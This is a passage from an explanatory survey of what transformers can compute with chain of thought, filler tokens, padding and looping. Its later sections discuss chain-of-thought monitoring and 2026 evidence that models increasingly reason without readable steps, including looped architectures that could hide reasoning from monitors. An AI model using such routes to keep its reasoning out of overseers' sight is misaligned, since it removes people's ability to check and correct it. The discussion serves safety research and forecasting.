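Since $(q^2+1)(k^2+1) - (qk+1)^2 = (q-k)^2$, the score is exactly 1 when $q = k$ and below 1 otherwise. For example, the score for cells 3 and 4 is $13/\sqrt{170} \approx 0.997$. If all the attention goes to the highest score, only exact matches receive it. The model can use the same method to find the right swap in the input when it tracks the cups.

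A head may visit one cell many times, and all those visits would tie. The construction therefore subtracts a small penalty that shrinks at later tokens, so that the most recent visit wins. The penalty must not be large enough to make a neighbouring cell win. The scores for an exact match and for the pair of cells $i$ and $i-1$ differ by at least $1/(2i^4)$, and for $i \ge 5$ the penalty is based on

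$$\frac{6}{100\,i(i-1)(i-2)(i-3)},$$

which is smaller. One attention layer can assemble it from the fractions $1/i$, $1/(i-1)$, $1/(i-2)$ and $1/(i-3)$.

### What the construction assumes

The upper bounds hold for ordinary log-precision transformers. The Turing machine construction needs three further assumptions.

- **Saturated attention.** Softmax always gives some weight to near misses. For cells 999 and 1,000 the score falls short of 1 by only about $5 \times 10^{-13}$, so a softmax model would need extremely sharp attention to tell them apart.
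- **Strict causal masking.** Each position attends only to earlier positions and not to itself. Otherwise the most recent token at the current head position would be the current token, which has no write to report yet.
- **Projected pre-norm.** Standard transformers normalise a layer's entire input vector. The construction lets each layer first select part of that vector, so that it can normalise the four numbers of the hash without interference from the rest.

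These changes to the architecture are modest, but they mean the theorem applies to an idealised version of the models in use. *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (Jiang, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) removed the need for hard attention. It proved that softmax transformers with chain of thought can compute anything a Turing machine can, provided they have relative positional encodings, which represent the distance between tokens. But Turing-completeness allows unlimited steps, so it does not by itself preserve the rate of one token per machine step.

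### Simulating circuits instead

*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proved a similar result with circuits in place of Turing machines. With $T$ steps, a transformer can solve any problem that circuits with $T$ gates can solve. The model writes the value of one gate per token, with each gate coming after its inputs. Each position's encoding specifies the type of the next gate and where its two inputs are. Attention fetches the two values, and a feedforward network combines them. The circuit can be very deep because each written value returns to the bottom layer as input.

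The transformers of Li and colleagues can store each number in a constant number of bits, although the vectors must grow to about $\log n$ entries to tell positions apart. But Li and colleagues allow a different transformer for each input length, with the circuit for that length built into its position encodings. With polynomially many steps, these transformers solve exactly the problems in P/poly, the class of problems with polynomial-size circuits. This class contains P and also some undecidable problems, such as the halting problem with each program encoded as the length of a string. Merrill and Sabharwal use one set of weights for all lengths and get exactly P.

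Li and colleagues also tightened the upper bound for logarithmically many steps from L to TC0. If a model writes $c \log_2 n$ binary tokens, only $n^c$ chains are possible. A circuit can try all of them in parallel and keep the one in which every token is what the model would have written. This takes constant depth and polynomial size, so the model stays in TC0. Merrill and Sabharwal had left open whether a model with a logarithmic chain could solve L-complete problems. It cannot, unless TC0 equals L.

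The team trained small transformers on four tasks: composing rearrangements of five objects, repeatedly squaring a number modulo a prime, evaluating circuits, and adding modulo a fixed number. Only addition is known to be easy in parallel. For repeated squaring, the chain of thought lists the intermediate results. Starting from 2 modulo 997, these are 4, 16, 256, and 731.

Some models had to answer immediately, while others learned to write a chain of intermediate results first. A third group learned to predict the same results but could not reread them, which tested whether the benefit came only from richer training data. On the five-object task, accuracy without a chain was about 20% most of the time, no better than guessing one of five numbers, and only the models with a chain solved it well. On all three serial tasks, models with a chain also did better than the third group, most clearly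 when they had few layers. The models therefore benefited from reading their own output, as the theory predicts, although the researchers had designed the chains for them.

### How many steps some problems need

Theorists have proved few lower bounds on the length of a chain, according to *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026). The result on logarithmic chains implies that any problem outside TC0 needs more than logarithmically many steps. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (Amiri, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proves much stronger bounds, without relying on unproved conjectures, for models in which each attention head selects a single position.

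| Problem | Minimum chain length | Shortest chain they constructed |
|---|---|---|
| Parity of $N$ bits | Proportional to $N$ | Same |
| Middle digit of the product of two $N$-digit binary numbers | Proportional to $N$ | $N \log N$, for the whole product |
| Median of $N$ numbers | Proportional to $N$ | Same |
| Route through a graph with $E$ arrows, $V$ nodes and no cycles | Proportional to $E \log V$ | Same |

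The proof for parity fixes some of the input bits so that every vector in the model depends on only a bounded number of the remaining bits. If the chain is much shorter than the input, fixing a few more bits determines every token in the chain, including the answer, while many input bits remain free. Flipping any free bit changes the parity but not the answer, so the answer must be wrong for some inputs.

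Amiri and colleagues found that a regular language either is in AC0, in which case this type of model needs no chain, or requires a chain that grows in proportion to the input length. Tracking five cups includes the case where only two of them move, which is parity, so it needs a linear chain. Writing the cups' order after each swap is therefore the best possible in this model, up to a constant factor.

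The weakness of these bounds is that they assume a particular attention rule. Parity, multiplication and the median are all in TC0, and some other theoretical transformers can compute parity with no chain. Amiri and colleagues leave open whether such models could learn to solve any of the four problems with much shorter chains. Their experiments suggest that such short chains are hard to learn. On parity with up to 500 bits, trained transformers succeeded when the chain included only every second or third intermediate result, but failed when it skipped many more.

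### Blank tokens in place of reasoning

A chain of thought gives a model extra computation and a place to write intermediate results. In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) separated the two by replacing the chain with a row of dots. The dots contain no information, but the model computes a vector at each dot in every layer, and later positions can use those vectors.

Their main task, 3SUM, asks whether a list of digit strings contains three that add up to zero in every place, ignoring carries. The strings 75, 22 and 13 qualify because $7+2+1$ and $5+2+3$ both end in 0. Dots suit this problem because each dot can add one pair of strings, and the next layer can check all the pairs for a matching third string at the same time.

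The researchers trained a four-layer model with 34 million parameters. On lists of 12 three-digit strings, it reached 100% accuracy with dots. Without dots it reached 66%, which is close to chance, despite training for five times as many steps. Both versions could learn the task on lists of six.

In the other task, 2SUM-Transform, the model counts pairs that add up to zero, but a hidden shift has changed all the digits. Only the last input token identifies the shift, so the model can't start counting until it has read the whole list. The best runs reached 93.6% accuracy with filler tokens, 95.1% with a written chain and 78.7% with neither. Always giving the most common answer scored 63%.

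Pfau and colleagues tested whether a trained 3SUM model used the dots for computation. They froze everything except its last attention layer, which they retrained to answer after fewer dots. Accuracy rose steadily with the number of dots and reached 98% at 60% of the original number.

The models learned to use dots only under special training. Half of the examples had dots, and the other half had written chains that listed the sums of all pairs in a fixed order, a procedure the models could carry out in parallel over the dots. When trained with dots alone, they stayed at about 71% accuracy on lists of 14 in all three runs. They also failed to learn to use dots from chains closer to human reasoning, in which each step depends on the result of the last. Reasoning in ordinary text is mostly of this second kind, which may explain why Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 gained nothing from filler tokens in earlier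 tests.

Newer models gain some accuracy from filler tokens without such training. In *Reading Between the Dots* (2026), 50 filler tokens that counted upwards raised Kimi K2's accuracy on the 2-fact addition task from 27.3% to 35.6%, while 50 dots raised DeepSeek V3's from 21.1% to 24.1%. Filler placed before the question did not help, which fits the idea that the model uses the extra positions to work on the question.

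### The exact power of padding and looping

Dots cannot replace written steps on some problems. Adding polynomially many dots to an input leaves its length polynomial, so the circuit for a single pass still has constant depth and polynomial size, and the padded transformer stays in TC0. If TC0 differs from NC1, the transformer cannot track the five cups through swap lists of every length with polynomially many dots, but it can by writing the cups' order after each swap. In the hard-attention model of Amiri and colleagues, even computing parity takes more than polynomially many dots, and the proof does not rely on a conjecture.

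Pfau and colleagues had left open whether padding lets transformers solve everything in TC0. *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) proved that saturated transformers with polynomial padding recognise exactly the languages in uniform TC0. The proof uses the description of TC0 by logical sentences with majority quantifiers. On an input of length $n$, there are $n^k$ ways to assign positions to a sentence's $k$ variables, and the construction gives each assignment its own padding token. The layers evaluate the sentence from the inside out, using attention at each quantifier to count how many of the relevant assignments make the inner part true. For example, 3SUM is the problem of deciding whether positions $i$, $j$ and $k$ exist whose strings add up to zero, so $n^3$ padding tokens would cover every choice.

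Padding makes the computation wider, while looping makes it deeper by running a block of layers repeatedly with the same weights. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that with polynomial padding and about $(\log n)^d$ repetitions, for any $d \ge 1$, transformers recognise exactly $\mathsf{TC}^d$, the problems solvable by polynomial-size majority circuits of depth proportional to $(\log n)^d$. For $d = 1$ this class includes NL, so it includes graph connectivity and the five cups. A looped model needs only logarithmically many repetitions for the cups, while the written chain takes one token per swap.

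In the proof for looping, a padded transformer translates any problem in the class into a complete problem and then solves that one. For NL, the complete problem is graph connectivity. Once the model can solve every problem in NL, it can carry out more powerful translations, which reduce every problem in $\mathsf{TC}^d$ to evaluating a circuit of the right depth.

Taken over all $d$, these models recognise exactly NC, the class of problems that polynomially many processors can solve in a number of rounds bounded by a power of $\log n$. Chain of thought reaches P, which most theorists believe is larger, but it has to produce its tokens in sequence. When both methods use the same number of iterations, looping has the advantage. According to *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025), earlier work showed that looping can reproduce any deterministic computation that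 a chain of thought performs in the same number of iterations. With only logarithmically many iterations, looping can track the cups, but chain of thought cannot unless TC0 equals NC1.

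## What the theorems can and cannot forecast

Merrill's theorems concern idealised models and inputs of unlimited length, but people use them to predict how real models will behave. The theorems support fairly precise estimates of how long an input a model with a given number of layers can handle. They give much weaker support to the broader forecasts that language models will stop improving at a low level of ability and that AI systems will always do their hard reasoning in readable text.

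### How far a fixed number of layers reaches

Combining a million swaps repeatedly in pairs takes 20 rounds, but one round may need several layers. In *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) counted the layers needed for graph connectivity and for regular languages, which include the five-cups problem.

For regular languages, their transformer uses the same pairwise merging, but on every round it must also work out which positions take part. A looped model uses the same weights on every round and has to do this by dividing position numbers, which brings the cost to eight layers per round. In an ordinary transformer each layer has its own weights, which can store the number of the round, and four layers are enough. The ordinary transformer then needs

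$$4\lceil \log_2 n \rceil + 5$$

layers for an input of length $n$. With 32 layers it can handle any input of up to 64 symbols, and with 80 layers up to 262,144. The paper's introduction gives higher figures, 107 and about 440,000, which leave out the rounding up in the formula.

For graph connectivity, let $B_\ell(i,j)$ mean that some route from node $i$ to node $j$ uses at most $2^\ell$ arrows. Then

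$$B_{\ell+1}(i,j) \iff \exists k.\ B_\ell(i,k) \wedge B_\ell(k,j).$$

A route of up to eight arrows, for example, consists of two routes of up to four that meet at some node $k$. The model has one padding token for every triple $(i,k,j)$, and each token checks whether $k$ is a meeting point between $i$ and $j$. Each doubling of the route length takes two layers, and the total for a graph with $n$ nodes is $2\lceil \log_2 n \rceil + 18$. By this formula, 32 layers suffice for 128 nodes and 80 layers for 2.1 billion.

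Merrill and Sabharwal call the limits at 80 layers "practically unbounded". For graphs, that is true only of the limit set by the number of layers, because the construction also needs $n^3$ padding tokens. A graph of 128 nodes takes about two million padding tokens, and one of 2.1 billion nodes would take about $10^{28}$. In a real model, padding would therefore limit the size of the graph long before the number of layers did.

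These figures guarantee that suitable weights exist. A better construction might achieve more with the same number of layers, and training might not find weights that perform as well.

### What trained models reach

To see what training finds, Merrill and Sabharwal used $A_5$, the five-object task from the state-space experiments. They trained ordinary transformers on 100 million sequences of up to 1,024 elements. In one series every vector had 512 entries and the number of layers ranged from 6 to 24. In the other, every model had 6 layers and the width of the vectors ranged from 128 to 1,024. They measured a model's reach as the last position at which it was still at least 95% accurate, and kept the best of several training runs. The results fit two simple formulas, where $n$ is the reach, $d$ the number of layers and $w$ the width:

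$$d = 4.8\log_2 n - 15.8 \qquad\text{and}\qquad n = 7.2\log_2 w - 41.7.$$

Doubling the sequence length a model can handle therefore takes about 4.8 more layers, close to the 4 in the construction. Doubling the width adds only about seven elements to that length. By these formulas, a 24-layer model can handle about 310 elements, and a six-layer model would need vectors with about $2^{49}$ entries to handle as many.

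Both fits are close, with $r^2$ of 0.93 for depth and 0.98 for width, although the width fit uses only four widths. Extending the depth formula to 80 layers gives a reach of about a million elements, but this is a long extrapolation from a single artificial task on which the deepest model had 24 layers. Still, the theory predicted the shape of both curves and left only the constants to be fitted, and no other forecast drawn from Merrill's work has done as well.

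The trained models' behaviour matched their expressive power here, but it won't always. In the earlier experiments on state-space models, small models needed more layers as sequences grew, even on a task inside TC0. A proof that suitable weights exist is therefore weak evidence that training will find them.

### The argument for a low ceiling

A more pessimistic forecast starts from the TC0 bound. If serious reasoning includes problems outside TC0, it seems to follow that language models can't reason in general, however large they become.

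The conclusion doesn't follow, because people rarely restrict a language model to a single pass. Kolaitis and Sengupta note that most modern models use chain of thought, which is enough for tracking the cups. A model that can run code can track them even more easily by writing a few lines that apply the swaps one by one, leaving the serial work to the interpreter. The program is the same length for ten swaps as for a million. Looping also removes the single-pass limit.

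*Whirlwind Tour of Chain of Thought Literature Relevant to Automating Alignment Research* (sevdeawesome, 2024), a post on the forum LessWrong, drew the opposite lesson from the same theorems. It argued that next-token prediction could lead to artificial general intelligence because intermediate steps make up for the weakness of direct prediction.

Transformers that write polynomially long chains of thought can only solve problems in P. This limit isn't very restrictive either, since it also applies to any ordinary computer that runs for polynomial time. The remaining constraint is the computation the steps require.

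The open problems that AI solved in 2026 are also evidence against a low ceiling on what these models can do. AI models proved that VP ≠ VNP and refuted the exponential time hypothesis. These results don't contradict the TC0 bound, which concerns problems with infinitely many inputs. An open question is a single input with a single answer, and complexity classes don't measure how hard that answer is to find. The proofs show that a model family can be severely limited in a single pass and still prove results that specialists in complexity theory had not managed to prove.

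### Worst cases and typical cases

The limits on a single pass are also about worst cases. If a transformer cannot solve a problem, it must fail on some inputs, but those inputs could be as rare as one in a billion. Whether typical inputs are hard too depends on the problem.

For the cups, they are. Let $s_1, \dots, s_n$ be a list of rearrangements of five objects. Pick random rearrangements $r_1, \dots, r_n$ and replace the list by

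$$s_1 r_1,\quad r_1^{-1} s_2 r_2,\quad \dots,\quad r_{n-1}^{-1} s_n r_n.$$

Every entry of the new list is random, but the added rearrangements cancel between neighbours, so the new list has the same combined effect as the original list followed by $r_n$. Undoing $r_n$ gives the original answer. A model that was right on 60% of random lists could therefore be used to solve any list, by running it on many random versions and taking the most common recovered answer. A constant-depth circuit can do all of this in parallel. So if TC0 differs from NC1 even without the uniformity requirement, no transformer can stay 60% accurate in a single pass on random lists of every length.

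Graph connectivity, by contrast, is easy to guess on dense random graphs. In a graph of 100 nodes where each possible arrow is present with probability one half, the chance that no two-step route leads from A to B is $(3/4)^{98}$, less than one in a trillion. A model that always answered "yes" would therefore almost never be wrong. The hard cases are graphs whose routes are long and have few alternatives.

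For most work people give language models, such as writing software or checking a legal argument, nobody has an exact description of the typical input, so the theorems cannot give a failure rate.

### The forecast that reasoning will stay visible

Some people in AI safety saw the limit on a single pass as good news, because if a model has to write out its reasoning to solve hard problems, people can read what it is planning. The July 2024 LessWrong post by sevdeawesome expanded on comments by a forum member called Bogdan, who cited Merrill and Sabharwal's papers. Bogdan argued that developers will keep choosing architectures that train in parallel, and that such architectures can probably express little in a single pass, so capable systems will rely on chain of thought. sevdeawesome hoped that AI researchers would be "forced to do 'out loud' reasoning" on some problems.

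A forum commenter who cited the same papers estimated the chance that future architectures would still need chain of thought at "probably >90%".

That number is for the narrow claim that parallel architectures will keep needing intermediate steps to gain expressive power. The claim has held up well. To conclude that hard reasoning will stay visible, one must also assume that the problems people care about need more serial steps than a single pass can perform, that models will take those extra steps in text, and that readers will be able to tell from the text what the model is doing. Someone replying to the comment already asked how many serial steps are enough, and suggested human reasoning as the best guide. Bogdan also acknowledged that developers might later replace written steps with a less transparent kind of recurrence.

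### Reasoning without written steps in 2026

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests leading models before their release. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AISI, 2026) reports that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. The accompanying technical paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), reports that some are weakening faster than the institute expected.

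*AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, describes a test in which models had to solve mathematics problems without writing any working. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems estimated to take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the models that AISI had tested before solved problems estimated to take at most about 6 minutes.

In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) traced part of this trend to ordinary pretraining. They found that models reason better without written steps when the base model has lower perplexity, meaning it predicts text more accurately. Some architectural changes also improved this ability. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects more evidence of the correlation with perplexity. Since pretraining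 is meant to lower perplexity, models can become less dependent on written steps without anyone intending it.

Other researchers remove the written steps on purpose. In *Learning through Internalization*, Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues (2026) trained transformers to track a changing state step by step in text. They then gradually deleted the steps from the training data until the model had to give the final state directly. Their tests included four-layer models and sequences of 15 to 25 updates. For a given number of parameters, wide networks learned to work without the written steps more reliably than deep ones, which suggests that the models found parallel shortcuts rather than carrying out one step per layer. However, accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of input fell as the written steps were removed.

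Tsilivis and colleagues also proved that a simplified one-layer transformer can learn parity over an unknown subset of the input bits from written steps, and keep the ability as the steps are removed. Learning this task from the answers alone is computationally hard. So even if every model trained in the usual way lacks an ability, a forecaster can't conclude that the architecture rules it out, because another way of training might work.

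In a continuous chain of thought, the model still makes extra passes, but it feeds a vector back into itself instead of writing a token. Gatmiry, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Learn Your Own Thoughts*, trained models to do this on parity, graph reachability and the addition of long numbers. They gave the models only the final answers and raised the difficulty gradually. The models matched or outperformed earlier ones that needed examples of the intermediate steps during training.

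GPT-6 Astra, a leading commercial model, uses looping in part of its network, as Kahn (2026) reported in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed*. Several safety experts told Kahn that they worried less about Astra than about the precedent, since other companies might copy the technique and take it further. OpenAI researchers replied that they had limited the looping to keep the model's reasoning legible. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, expected monitoring to become harder, but "for reasons not contingent on architecture changes". The finding about perplexity supports his view, as does the machine learning writer Sebastian Raschka's argument in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning* (2026) that stronger models write less because they make fewer mistakes and backtrack less.

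### Why the theorems allow this

None of these findings conflicts with Merrill's results. The limit on a single pass concerns inputs of unlimited length, while AISI's test used problems of ordinary length. The formulas for depth show how much fits into a fixed number of layers. The tasks that Tsilivis and colleagues mainly used, counting in a cycle and rearranging three objects, are in TC0, so the limit does not rule them out.

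The time a person takes to solve a problem also doesn't measure how many serial steps the problem requires. A student works largely one step at a time, whereas each layer of a transformer performs a huge number of operations in parallel. A problem that takes a person 40 minutes may be solvable with many parallel operations and few serial steps.

Pachocki said that the longest chain of sequential computation behind one token in current leading models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's (吕, 2026, *OpenAI新模型陷入失控争议，首席科学家回应*). If so, depth has grown little, and much of the recent gain in reasoning without text probably comes from training that makes better use of the available layers. An upper bound on expressive power can't predict that kind of gain, because it doesn't show how far below the bound today's models are.

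Doubling the number of layers can matter a great deal, depending on the problem. For regular languages, the formula's guaranteed input length rises from 262,144 with 80 layers to about 275 billion with 160. If a problem has no parallel shortcut, as most theorists believe of circuit evaluation, doubling the layers only doubles the number of steps that fit into a forward pass.

The theorems count serial steps, whether or not a person can read them. Merrill and Sabharwal's work on depth gives a reason to doubt the forecast, since about 20 repetitions of a block of layers can replace a written chain of a million tokens in tracking cups. Buck Shlegeris, who heads the safety organisation Redwood Research, warned that a large increase in the number of loops would destroy the value of monitoring chains of thought, according to 吕. The theorems can't confirm his prediction, but they do show that loops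 can do serial work that would otherwise be done in text.

Text that a model needs can also be uninformative. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) shows this in four models from the Qwen-3 and Gemma-4 families. Even so, *Monitoring Monitorability* found that the written reasoning of current leading models makes them generally but not perfectly monitorable, and that longer chains are typically easier to monitor than short ones. Developers can also influence monitorability. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) presented a training method that made written reasoning a better guide to what models would do.

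Losing the written reasoning would not end all oversight either. In *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026) compared models that reason in words with models that reason in vectors, testing whether monitors could tell when a model had relied on a hint. The monitors' success depended more on the task and on how much of the model's internals they could inspect than on whether the model reasoned in words.
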